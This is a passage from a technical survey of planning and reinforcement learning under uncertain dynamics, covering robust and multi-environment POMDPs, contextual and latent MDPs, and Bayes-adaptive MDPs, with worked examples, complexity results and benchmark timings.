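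The order of moves matters far more in another of their examples, where the agent can guarantee 150 if nature has to choose before the agent acts, but only 30 if nature chooses after seeing the action.

They also sorted six earlier methods for robust POMDPs by these assumptions. Four of them, including Osogami's, let nature choose at every step after seeing the agent's action. The other two make it choose once, in advance. One of the four, by Soroush Saghafian, defines the problem with a single unknown model that stays fixed, but its algorithm solves the version in which nature may choose again.

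If a model wrongly assumes that the parameter can change at each step, its guarantee still holds when the parameter is constant, because a nature that may change its choice can also keep it fixed. The agent may be needlessly cautious, though, and the example of the doors shows that the resulting policy can be worse than another in every environment. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a plan for a drone with a constant drift may fail badly in changing wind, which its guarantee doesn't cover.

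The stepwise methods also fit multi-environment POMDPs poorly because the choice of environment fixes all the transition probabilities together, so nature can't set them independently. One biologist's model may have the birds breed quickly and die young, while another's has them breed slowly and live long. A method that assumes independence would also guard against birds that breed slowly and die young, a combination found in neither model.

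### What the worst case costs to compute

Solving a general finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, whether it has one environment or several. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* proves this for the worst case and shows that approximating the answer is just as hard in general.

A deterministic policy needs an entry for every possible history, so writing one down can take exponential space. The algorithm in the proof avoids this by guessing a policy one action at a time. As soon as it has guessed everything the agent would do after some history, it computes the value vector of that part of the policy and erases the actions. It does this for $n$ policies, which are enough, and checks whether some mixture of their value vectors reaches the desired guarantee.

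Special kinds of POMDP behave less uniformly, as Bovy and colleagues found in 2026:

| What the agent observes | One environment | Worst case over several |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed signals, with no randomness anywhere | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The state or nothing, with the same chance in every state | NP-complete | NP-complete, if only that chance varies |
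| The state or nothing, with a chance that depends on the state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete, even if only these chances vary |
| Anything | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The fourth and fifth rows differ because of what the adversary can do in each. If the agent has the same chance of seeing the state everywhere, a higher chance never hurts it, so the worst environment is the one with the lowest chance, and the agent can plan for that one alone. If the chance depends on the state, one environment can reveal more than another in some states and less in others, so there may be no single environment that is worst for every policy.

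In practice, running time depends heavily on the number of environments. In 2025, Bovy and colleagues tested AB-HSVI on RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a robot on a grid has to find out which rocks are good. Each environment has a different selection of good rocks. On a three-by-three grid with one good rock and two environments, solving the worst-case problem took 2.11 times the total time needed to solve the environments as separate POMDPs. The ratio rose to 17.68 with three environments and 65.09 with four.

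The factor can differ between problems with the same number of environments. It was only 5.49 when two of the three rocks were good, which also makes three environments. The layout also affects the running time. On a four-by-four grid with two environments, AB-HSVI took 131 seconds when the rocks were near the robot's starting position and 1,589 seconds when they were far away.

The extra time improves the return. On RockSample, the guaranteed return was close to what the robot could achieve if it knew the environment, and far above what it achieved when it planned for one environment but was in another.

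The newer algorithm from *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* is often much faster. The times below are for problems with two environments, and both programs had a limit of one hour:

| Problem | Steps | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 3 × 3 grid | 4 | 1.7 s | 0.23 s |
| RockSample, 6 × 6 grid | 6 | 43 s | 19 s |
| RockSample, 4 × 4 grid | 7 | Over an hour | 154 s |
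| Robot navigation | 2 | 304 s | 0.02 s |
| Robot navigation, same map | 6 | Over an hour | 914 s |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older method, which is designed to approximate but here had to run with no tolerance for error. According to the 2026 paper, however, loosening the tolerance made no significant difference to the older method's speed.

The new algorithm can handle quite a few environments if the episode is short. It solved a RockSample problem with 35 environments, 574 states and five steps in 13 minutes. Episode length is the main obstacle. On the robot navigation map, going from two steps to six made the calculation about 41,000 times slower. The longest horizon it managed on any problem was seven steps, whereas an episode in PAIRED's mazes can last 250.

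For longer problems, researchers have to give up exact solutions. Work on hidden-model POMDPs limits the agent to a *finite-state controller*, a policy with a small fixed number of memory states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a program can efficiently find the environment where a given controller does worst. Robohub presents a method that adjusts the controller to do better in that environment and then repeats the search. The worst-case return of the final controller is exact, but a different controller, or one with more memory, might guarantee a higher return.

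## Contextual and latent MDPs: parameters the agent sees and parameters it does not

An agent doesn't need to guard against the worst environment when it can see which environment it is in, or when the environment is hidden but the agent meets the same few often enough to learn how common each one is. Research on contextual and latent MDPs deals with these two situations, mostly on levels where the agent sees the state $s$ exactly.

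### One name, two problems

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) uses the example of a website choosing articles and advertisements for its visitors. A visitor's behaviour depends on age, location and device, which stay fixed during a visit. The paper defines a *contextual MDP* as a tuple $\langle\mathcal C,S,A,\mathcal M\rangle$, where $\mathcal M$ maps each *context* $c$ in the set $\mathcal C$ to an MDP with states $S$ and actions $A$. The context plays the same role as $\theta$. As in a UPOMDP, the definition specifies no distribution over it, and the environment may choose it at random, adversarially or in some other way.

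The definition also allows the context to be visible to the agent or hidden from it. Hallak and his coauthors call the visible case the simplest, because one can learn a separate model for each context when there are only a few. They devote most of the paper to hidden contexts. Later papers use "contextual MDP" for both cases. The policy in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) takes the context as an input, while the agent in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) directly observes neither the context nor the state.

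Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study how well agents do in new environments without further training. They define a contextual MDP broadly enough to cover both seen and unseen parameters. It is the reduced POMDP with the context $c$ as $\theta$ and a distribution $p(c)$ as the prior, and the observation function determines whether the agent sees $c$. Removing $p(c)$ leaves a UPOMDP with a fixed $\theta$. The survey ranks policies by their average return over the test contexts, so it supplies a decision rule as well as a prior.

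Hallak and colleagues considered adding the context to the state but decided against it. With $K$ contexts, at most one in $K$ entries of the larger model's transition table can be nonzero, and $K$ separate tables store only those entries. They also worried that the larger model would generalize less well. These are good reasons to store and learn the model differently, but they don't affect which policies are best, because every policy has the same returns in both formulations.

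An agent can see part of a context while the rest is hidden. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which knows its destination but may have to infer other conditions as it drives. In a simulator, the designer can often choose what the agent sees. In *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters*, Reale and Russell (2022) simulated a drone whose payload weight and surrounding air temperature varied between flights. To study one as a hidden parameter, they added the other to the state the agent sees.

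### What seeing θ is worth

In the door example with even odds, an agent that sees where the prize is earns 10 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 7. An agent that can't see this does best by opening the left door, which earns 5 on average. Seeing $\theta$ is worth the difference of 2, which is the most reward the agent should give up to look behind the doors. The signal that is right 80% of the time raises the best average only to 5.6, so it is worth 0.6.

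For any prior $\mu$, with $V^\star_\theta$ again the best achievable return on level $\theta$, the value of seeing $\theta$ from the start is

$$G(\mu)=\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,V^\star_\theta-\max_\pi\bar U_\mu(\pi).$$

The maximum is over policies that don't see $\theta$. $G$ is never negative, because an agent that sees $\theta$ can ignore it. $G$ is also the smallest expected regret under $\mu$ for an agent that doesn't see $\theta$. If the prize is on the left with probability 0.9, looking is worth 0.4. If that probability is 0.3, an agent that can't look does no better than the 3 it gets by leaving, so looking is worth $5.8-3=2.8$. Looking is worth less under every other prior, and 2.8 is also the minimax regret.

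The amount depends on what $\theta$ includes. A simulator usually generates its chance events from a random seed. If the seed were part of the context, an agent that saw the context could predict every chance event. In the milk example, it would know which night the milk will sour, not just the fridge's setting. Kirk and colleagues leave such seeds out of the context because nobody controls the corresponding randomness in the real world.

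### One policy for every level

Suppose that the agent's first observation includes $\theta$ and that it may use any history-dependent policy. For each level, take a policy $\pi^\star_\theta$ that is optimal there, and combine them:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid h,\theta)=\pi^\star_\theta(a\mid h).$$

A history that begins with $\theta$ can occur only on level $\theta$, so the combined instructions never conflict. In the value vector of $\hat\pi$, the entry for each level $\theta$ is $V^\star_\theta$, the highest value any policy can achieve there. Hence $\hat\pi$ has the highest expected return under every prior, the highest worst-case return, and no regret on any level. This makes it optimal under the principle of insufficient reason, maximin and minimax regret, and choosing it requires no prior.

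Other policies are also optimal under maximin. When the agent can see where the prize is, its worst level is the one with the smaller prize, worth 4. An agent that always finds that prize but finds the larger one only 40% of the time still guarantees 4, so maximin ranks it equal to an agent that always finds the prize on both levels.

The argument also holds only if the agent sees $\theta$ before its first action. If the prize's position appears only after the agent has opened a door, both levels begin with the same history, and the agent has to treat them alike when it chooses a door.

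### When the network is too small

A designer can store a separate policy for each context when there are ten, but not when there are more levels than any computer can list, as in the mazes. One neural network then has to handle every level, and adjusting its weights to improve performance on one can worsen it on another.

A very small network shows the problem. An agent sees a room number $n$, which is 1, 2 or 3. The prize is behind the left door in rooms 1 and 3 and behind the right door in room 2, and finding it earns 1. The network has a single unit, which sets the probability of opening the left door to

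$$p_n=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wn+c)}}.$$

Training can adjust only $w$ and $c$, so $p_n$ rises with the room number, falls with it or stays constant. It can't be high in rooms 1 and 3 and low in room 2. The network can come as close as desired to any of these three policies:

| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left in room 1 only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left in room 3 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

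The prior matters again, even though the agent sees $\theta$, because the network should sacrifice performance in the least likely room. Without a prior, which room that should be depends on the decision rule.

A single network can't guarantee a success rate above ½, because if it opened the left door more than half the time in rooms 1 and 3, it would also do so in room 2. Choosing one of the three policies at random guarantees ⅔. An unrestricted agent could reproduce this lottery with a single policy, but no setting of $w$ and $c$ can. Under any prior, some setting succeeds about two-thirds of the time or more, so the value under the least favorable prior is ⅔, compared with the ½ that a single network can guarantee. The two linear programs for multi-environment POMDPs had equal values because they allowed every mixture of policies.

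A separate input for each room would solve this small problem. In practice, giving a network the context doesn't reliably help. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which agents with direct access to the context did not always outperform agents that only trained on a range of contexts. Extra information can't make an optimal unrestricted policy worse, so the cause must be the network, its training or the difference between training and test contexts, but the comparison doesn't show which. An agent can also lose access to the context after training. Kirk and colleagues point out that a simulator can provide a floor's friction to a robot that won't have that information in the real world.

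### Latent MDPs

If the context is hidden but nature draws it from a fixed distribution, the result is a *latent MDP*. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, define it as $M$ MDPs with common states and actions, together with mixing weights $w_1,\dots,w_M$ that add up to one. At the start of each episode, nature picks environment $m$ with probability $w_m$. The agent sees the states and rewards but never $m$, and it looks for a policy that achieves

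$$V^\star=\max_\pi\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,\mathbb E^\pi_m\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}r_t\Big].$$

This is a reduced POMDP with $\theta=m$ and the weights as its prior. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the construction in a footnote. Other names for the model include hidden-model MDP, multi-model MDP, concurrent MDP and contextual MDP. Without the weights, the set of environments is a *multi-environment MDP*, the fully observed version of a multi-environment POMDP. A planner may then look for the policy with the best worst-case performance instead of the best average performance.

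In this model, a reward is either 0 or 1, and its probability may differ between environments, so rewards are also evidence about which environment the agent is in. The belief update therefore weights each environment by the probability of the observed reward as well as that of the observed move. The earlier construction covers this case if the visible state includes the latest reward.

A belief has only $M$ entries, however many states there are, so a standard approximate planner can work on a grid of beliefs. With grid spacing $\epsilon$, Kwon and colleagues give an error of at most $\epsilon H^2$ and a running time proportional to $\epsilon^{-O(M)}H|S||A|$. The running time grows linearly with the number of states but exponentially with the number of environments, $M$.

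A simple fallback is a policy that uses only the current state and the number of steps left. Some such policy achieves at least $1/M$ of $V^\star$, or half when there are two environments. Let $V_m^\star$ be the best return in environment $m$. Knowing $m$ can't lower the best achievable return, so $V^\star\le\sum_m w_mV_m^\star$, and at least one of the $M$ terms is no smaller than $V^\star/M$. The optimal policy for that environment earns this much from episodes there alone, and rewards in the other environments can't be negative.

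Finding an exactly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard when the number of environments can grow, even if the planner is given all of them. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

### POMDP-lite

Chen and colleagues (2016) show that a latent MDP can include noisy observations, such as the reports in Tiger, if the noise concerns only something that doesn't change at random. They prove that a restricted kind of POMDP, which they call a *POMDP-lite*, is equivalent to a set of MDPs. A POMDP-lite has a fully visible part $x$ and a hidden parameter $\theta$ that is constant or changes deterministically.

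The harder half of the proof builds the MDPs from the POMDP-lite. If $\theta$ is constant, the trick is to put the latest observation in the state. Each MDP has states $(x,o)$, with a blank for $o$ before the first observation, and its transitions are

$$T_\theta\big((x',o')\mid(x,o),a\big)=P(x'\mid x,a,\theta)\,P(o'\mid x',a,\theta).$$

A wrong report in Tiger thus becomes a chance transition to a visible state. If the tiger is on the left, listening leads to the state "heard left" with probability 0.85 and to "heard right" with probability 0.15. If the tiger is on the right, the probabilities are reversed. If $\theta$ changes deterministically, the state also records the whole history, which together with the initial value of $\theta$ determines its current value.

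The milk problem is not a POMDP-lite when the owner has to rely on smell, because the milk's condition is hidden and changes at random. It becomes one if the carton has a strip that shows when the milk has gone bad. A maze is a POMDP-lite if moves are deterministic, since the map, the starting position and the agent's moves then determine its position.

The theorem doesn't make the best policy easy to find. An agent that doesn't know $\theta$ can't solve each MDP separately and then use the right solution, and the 2016 paper notes that computing the best policy for a given prior remains intractable. Its method makes planning easier by holding the belief fixed while it plans. Such a planner would see no benefit in gathering information, so the method adds a bonus for actions that are likely to change the belief. For a belief $b$ over $\theta$ and an MDP state $s$, the bonus is

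$$\beta\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\sum_\theta|b_{s'}(\theta)-b(\theta)|\Big],$$

where $b_{s'}$ is the belief after seeing the next state and $\beta$ is a constant.

In Tiger, the bonus for listening is $0.70\beta$ at even odds, about $0.36\beta$ after one report and $0.08\beta$ after two that agree. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no bonus, the planner opens a door too early, after the first report. With $\beta$ between about 2 and 16, it listens until one side has two more reports than the other. The paper proves that if $\beta$ is suitable and the bonuses shrink as the agent learns, the method is nearly optimal for the given prior at all but a polynomial number of steps.

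### Learning without knowing the environments

So far, the planner has known every environment, but a website usually has to learn how its groups of visitors behave without being told which group a visitor belongs to. It learns over many episodes, each with a newly drawn environment.

An agent's measured shortfall depends on what it is compared with. Hallak and colleagues compare it with an agent that knows the context of each episode. In the door example with even odds, that agent averages 7 per episode, so an agent that always opens the left door falls short by 2 per episode, however long it trains. Kwon and colleagues compare the learner with the best a planner can do when it knows the possible environments but not which one it is in. Always opening the left door at even odds matches that planner, so the shortfall is zero.

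Even by the easier standard, learning can take a very long time. Kwon and colleagues prove that there are latent MDPs for which finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{|S||A|}{M}\right)^{M}$$

episodes. The hard case works like a combination lock. Suppose there are six equally likely environments, and the agent enters a six-digit code, one digit per step:

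1. Environment 1 is the real lock. A correct digit lets the agent continue, while a wrong one sends it to a dead end. Completing the code earns 1.
2. The other five environments are decoys that never pay. Each reverses the lock's behaviour at one of the first five steps, so that the correct digit leads to the dead end and a wrong digit lets the agent continue.
3. Before its reversed step, a decoy accepts every digit. After that step, it treats digits as the real lock does.

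At each of the first five steps, exactly one of the environments still possible leads to the dead end, whatever digit the agent enters. A correct digit eliminates that step's decoy, while a wrong digit eliminates the environment that was behaving like the real lock, and the decoy takes its place. The chance of reaching the dead end at each step is therefore the same for every code, so the agent gets no hints about the code during these steps.

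Only the final reward is informative, and even the correct code earns it in one episode out of six. The agent has to search through a million codes. To get the full bound, Kwon and colleagues replace each digit with a small tree of choices, which gives about $|S||A|/M$ options per step. They also make the final reward random, so the correct code is only slightly more likely to earn it than the others, which adds the factor $1/\epsilon^2$.

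The lock becomes easy if somebody reveals the environment after each episode, even though this is too late for the agent to use in that episode. The agent can then look only at episodes in environment 1, where each dead end means the last digit was wrong. It needs at most nine wrong guesses per digit, or 54 in total. Since environment 1 comes up once in six episodes, 54 guesses take about 324 episodes on average.

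Kwon and colleagues turn this into a general algorithm. It counts transitions and rewards separately for each environment and plans with optimistic bonuses where the counts are small. Over $K$ episodes, its total shortfall is at most on the order of $H|S|\sqrt{M|A|HK}$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ and does not depend exponentially on $M$.

The lower bound grows exponentially with the number of environments $M$, but it doesn't show that learning becomes exponentially harder as episodes get longer while $M$ stays fixed. Kwon and colleagues prove that if all the environments are deterministic, about $H(|S||A|)^M$ episodes are enough, up to factors polynomial in $M$. They conjectured a similar bound for environments with randomness but left the question open.

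### Telling environments apart

If the agent isn't told after each episode which environment it was in, it can try to group similar episodes and learn a model for each group. Hallak and colleagues tested this with five random environments, each with 100 states and two actions. Grouping failed completely for episodes shorter than about 4,000 steps and almost always succeeded at 8,000. Adding more episodes didn't help when they were too short. A 4,000-step episode visits each of the 200 state-action pairs about 20 times on average.

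Much shorter episodes are enough if every step gives some evidence. An LMDP (latent MDP) is *δ-strongly separated* if, for any two of its environments and every state and action, the distributions of the next state differ by at least $\delta$ in *total variation distance*. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues show that, after the agent has seen $W$ states of a known model, the most likely environment is wrong with probability at most

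$$M\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}(W-1)\big).$$

With ten environments and $\delta=0.4$, 88 states bring this below 1%. Increasing the number of environments to a hundred adds only about 29 states, while keeping ten environments and reducing $\delta$ to 0.2 raises the number the bound requires from 88 to 347, about four times as many.

They prove that the episode length needed for efficient learning grows in the same way. No algorithm can learn all strongly separated latent MDPs in a polynomial number of episodes unless $H$ is at least on the order of

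$$\frac{\log(M/\epsilon)}{\delta^2}.$$

Their algorithm succeeds once $H$ is at least a constant times $\log(M|S|/\epsilon\delta)/\delta^2$, which is nearly the same. Kwon and colleagues had needed longer episodes, as well as either good initial estimates or further assumptions that made it possible to obtain such estimates. In their experiments, learning from good initial estimates led to a policy about as good as learning with the environment revealed after each episode, while learning from poor estimates led to a worse one.

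The proof of the lower bound modifies a hard problem such as the lock. It splits each environment into many copies that behave identically but also emit random symbols. Each copy has its own symbol frequencies, so any two copies are separated. But the frequencies are chosen so that, over a short episode, the symbols from all copies of one environment, taken together, look almost exactly like those from all copies of another. The symbols therefore give the agent almost no help with the original problem.

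Strong separation is a demanding requirement. The milk example doesn't meet it even if the owner can see whether the milk is sour. Fresh milk turns sour with probability 0.1 in the colder fridge and 0.5 in the warmer one, a distance of 0.4. But in both fridges, sour milk stays sour and a replacement is fresh the next morning. Those distances are therefore zero, and an owner who replaces the carton every evening learns nothing about the fridge.

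Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues also consider weaker conditions. One requires only that an optimal policy reveal the environment, but their learning guarantee then needs a suitable exploration policy, known in advance. Another requires that $N$ observed states always determine the environment. Efficient learning is then possible with episodes of length $2N$. This is nearly the shortest length that works, because for some problems with episodes of length $H=2N-n$, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $|A|^{n-1}$ episodes.

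Longer episodes help with learning but not with planning, because the agent still has to act well before it has identified the environment. Even for a known, strongly separated latent MDP, approximating the best return is NP-hard. The planning algorithm in the 2024 paper considers every possible history for the first $W$ steps, then picks the most likely environment and follows a policy for it. Its running time is $(|S||A|)^W$ times a polynomial. With two states, two actions and the 88 steps calculated above, the first factor is about $10^{53}$. The paper proves that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical puzzles, no general algorithm can substantially improve on this kind of growth.

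## Bayes-adaptive MDPs: a prior over the dynamics

A latent MDP has a short list of possible environments. Often the agent sees the state, but nobody can write such a list because any transition probability could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* (BAMDP) starts from a prior over those probabilities. It differs from the reduced POMDP mainly in what the state contains. The reduced POMDP includes $\theta$ as a hidden part of the state, while the BAMDP replaces it with the agent's current belief about $\theta$, which the agent can see.

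The idea dates from the early 1960s. Richard Bellman studied it under the name "adaptive control processes" (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011, *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*). Silver's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963) took a Bayesian approach to the same problem, and Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) is a book based on an MIT thesis. The current name comes from Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002), a dissertation on how to compute policies for such problems.

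### Counting transitions

Suppose that there are finitely many states and actions, that the rewards are known, and that $\theta$ is the whole table of transition probabilities, with $\theta^a_{ss'}$ for the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. The usual prior is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a distribution over probability distributions. For $k$ outcomes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, its density is proportional to

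$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i^{\phi_i-1},$$

where the positive numbers $\phi_i$ work like counts of past outcomes. With two outcomes it is a *Beta distribution*. Beta(1,1) is uniform, and Beta(10,10) has the same mean of 0.5 but concentrates near it.

Each state-action pair has its own Dirichlet distribution, so Bayes' rule reduces to counting. When action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, the count $\phi^a_{ss'}$ goes up by one and the others stay the same. The predicted probability of a next state is its share of the counts for that state-action pair.

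Suppose the carton in the milk example has the colour-changing strip, so the owner sees the milk's condition, but nobody knows the overnight chance of souring. The owner starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, with the count for "sour" first. Over ten nights that each begin with a fresh carton, two cartons turn sour. The counts are now 3 and 9, so the owner predicts souring with probability 0.25. A housemate who started from Beta(10,10) has counts of 12 and 18 from the same nights and predicts 0.4.

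The BAMDP's states are the pairs $(s,\phi)$ of a visible state and a full set of counts, known as *hyperstates*. Its transition function is

$$T'\big((s',\phi')\mid(s,\phi),a\big)=\frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi^a_{ss''}}\,\mathbf 1\big[\phi'=\phi+e^a_{ss'}\big],$$

where $e^a_{ss'}$ adds one to the matching count. The formula contains no unknowns, so the BAMDP is an ordinary MDP, although it has infinitely many states. Its best value satisfies

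$$V^\star(s,\phi)=\max_a\Big[\mathcal R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi^a_{ss''}}\,V^\star\big(s',\phi+e^a_{ss'}\big)\Big].$$

### The same problem with θ hidden

*An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) starts from a POMDP with hidden states $(s,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stays constant and $s$ is observed. This is the reduced POMDP with a continuous $\Theta$.

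To see that the two forms agree, take any prior $\mu$ and any history of states and actions, and let

$$m_t=\int\mu(\theta)\prod_{k<t}\theta^{a_k}_{s_ks_{k+1}}\,d\theta.$$

In the reduced POMDP, the probability of the history up to time $t$ is the product of $m_t$, the probability of the starting state, and the policy's probabilities for its actions. In the BAMDP, the probability of each new state under the current posterior is $m_{t+1}/m_t$. The ratios up to time $t$ multiply to $m_t$, because the intermediate terms cancel and $m_0=1$. So both forms give every history the same probability under every policy. The rewards depend only on the visible state and the action, so each policy has the same expected return in both forms, and the best achievable returns are equal.

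For example, suppose a slot machine pays with unknown probability $\theta$, which has a uniform prior. In the hidden form, the probability that it pays twice and then fails is $\int_0^1\theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=1/12$. In the counting form it is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14$, which is also $1/12$.

The counting form's transitions average over $\theta$, so a solver that works with hyperstates gets a policy's average return but not its return at any particular $\theta$. Maximin and minimax regret both require the return at each $\theta$, which the hidden form keeps. Poupart and colleagues prove that the expected return of a plan with a fixed number of steps is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. This polynomial is the plan's value vector, with an entry for every point of a continuous $\Theta$.

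### Two pulls

An agent has two pulls and a choice of two arms. The known arm pays 0.55 every time. The unknown arm pays 1 with probability $\theta$ and otherwise nothing. Four plans matter:

| Plan | Expected return given $\theta$ | Under Beta(1,1) | Under Beta(10,10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm twice | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Unknown arm, then known arm | $0.55+\theta$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Unknown arm, again only if it paid | $\theta^2+0.45\,\theta+0.55$ | 1.108 | 1.037 |
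| Unknown arm twice | $2\theta$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the uniform prior, one success raises the unknown arm's expected payment from 0.5 to 2/3, which makes it the better arm for the second pull. That possibility makes the unknown arm worth trying first. Under Beta(10,10), a success raises the expected payment only to 11/21, or about 0.52. The agent would return to the known arm whatever the first result, so trying the unknown arm first is worth at most 1.05, less than pulling the known arm twice.

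The two priors have the same mean and differ only in spread. For any prior with mean 0.5, the third plan is worth 1.025 plus the variance of $\theta$, so the agent should try the unknown arm first exactly when the variance exceeds 0.075. Beta(1,1) has a variance of about 0.083, and Beta(10,10) has a variance of about 0.012. A UPOMDP specifies only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. That range fixes neither the mean nor the variance, so it doesn't determine even the best first pull.

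The better first choice also depends on the number of pulls, because more pulls give the agent more time to use what it learns. Under Beta(2,2), trying the unknown arm first is worth 1.075 with two pulls, less than the known arm's 1.10. With three pulls it is worth 1.66, slightly more than the known arm's 1.65.

Poupart and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a BAMDP balances exploration and exploitation without a bonus like the one for POMDP-lites. A planner that held its counts fixed while looking ahead would compare 0.5 with 0.55 at each pull and always take the known arm.

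### Planning with counts

Looking $H$ steps ahead means considering up to $(|S||A|)^H$ possible futures. Different orders of the same transitions lead to the same counts, so a planner can merge some of these futures, but exact planning is practical only for short horizons or special problems. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call the general problem intractable and identify bandit problems, such as choosing among unknown arms, as the easier case. With an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor, the planner can compute a *Gittins index* for each arm separately, and the best policy always pulls the arm with the highest index.

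Poupart and colleagues' planner, Beetle, works with the polynomials. Each planning step multiplies the number of terms by up to $|S|$, so Beetle approximates every polynomial with a fixed set of simpler terms. BAMCP, the planner from *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), directly uses the equivalence between the two forms. It draws one $\theta$ from the current posterior at the start of each simulated run and keeps it until the run ends. The simulated histories have the right probabilities even though the planner never updates a posterior during a run.

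Another line of work trained neural networks to do the updating. VariBAD (Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) learns an approximate posterior from the episode so far and passes it to the policy along with the state. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues trace this approach back to 2001 and point out that such work takes the distribution over MDPs as fixed and doesn't study how the choice of distribution affects return or regret.

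### When the state is hidden too

The agent can easily count transitions only if it sees them. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) extends the model to an agent that doesn't see the state and may not know the observation probabilities either.

Suppose that the milk carton has no strip, so the owner has to sniff it. The carton is fresh on the first evening, the prior over the souring probability is Beta(1,1), and the owner leaves the carton alone for two nights. It smells fine on the first morning and off on the second. As before, sour milk smells off nine times in ten and fresh milk one time in ten. Three sequences of events could have produced these smells:

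| What the milk did | Posterior over the souring probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed fresh both nights | Beta(1,3) | 1/7 |
| Turned sour on the second night | Beta(2,2) | 9/14 |
| Turned sour on the first night | Beta(2,1) | 3/14 |

The owner knows what the counts would be in each case but not which case occurred, so the posterior is a weighted mixture of three Beta distributions. In general, the mixture has one component for each possible sequence of hidden states, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially with their length.

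Ross and colleagues therefore move the counts into the hidden state. A *Bayes-adaptive POMDP* has hidden states $(s,\phi,\psi)$, where $\phi$ counts transitions and $\psi$ counts observations, and the agent holds a belief over these triples. The counts change at every step, unlike the constant $\theta$ of the reduced POMDP, but they summarize the same prior and evidence. Averaging over $\theta$ gives both models the same probabilities for all observable histories, so their returns again agree. The posterior that was visible in the state is now part of the agent's belief.

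Some uncertainty may never go away. Suppose the owner knows nothing about either the smells or the transitions and has a prior that treats the two conditions symmetrically. "Sour milk smells off" and "fresh milk smells off" then explain any record of smells equally well. Ross and colleagues note that either explanation is good enough for predicting future observations. To decide whether to drink the milk, however, the owner needs other evidence, such as its taste.

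### Where the counts come from

Ross and colleagues suggest several sources for a prior. Manufacturers publish confidence intervals for the accuracy of their sensors, and a hospital may have data from earlier treatments. Without such knowledge, they recommend an "uninformative" prior. They prefer Harold Jeffreys's prior over the uniform distribution because it doesn't depend on how the designer writes the parameter. For the unknown arm, Jeffreys's prior is Beta(½,½), which makes trying that arm first worth 1.15. Both priors favour exploring, but by different margins, even though neither reflects any knowledge about the arm.

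The prior matters little once the agent has plenty of data, provided that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true $\theta$. But the agent earns rewards while it is still collecting data, and in the two-pull problem it has to choose its first arm before it has any data.

Most researchers assume that the Dirichlet distributions for different state-action pairs are independent, so a robot that slips on one tile learns nothing about the next. But if one free parameter, such as the floor's friction, governs all the tiles, one slip is evidence about all of them. Poupart and colleagues allow for this by tying together probabilities that the designer knows are equal. In a UPOMDP, the set $\Theta$ already records such connections, so independent Dirichlet distributions would discard part of what the designer specified.

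### A worst-case prior

*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) handles unknown dynamics in two ways, as a game against an opponent and as a Bayesian calculation. Minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning combines the two by letting the opponent, nature, choose the prior without knowing the agent's policy. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) studies a restricted version, and Kleine Buening and colleagues developed the approach further.

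As in PAIRED, they mostly let nature maximize regret, so that nature gains nothing by making all rewards zero. In the two-pull problem, a nature that minimizes return can limit the agent to the known arm's return of 1.10 with many priors, including Beta(10,10).

Under the regret criterion, the least favorable prior puts probability 11/29, or about 0.38, on an unknown arm that always pays and the rest on one that never does. The minimax-regret policy tries the unknown arm first with probability 18/29, or about 0.62, and pulls it again only if it paid. With the remaining probability, it uses the known arm for both pulls. Its expected regret is highest, at about 0.34, when the unknown arm always pays or never pays, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

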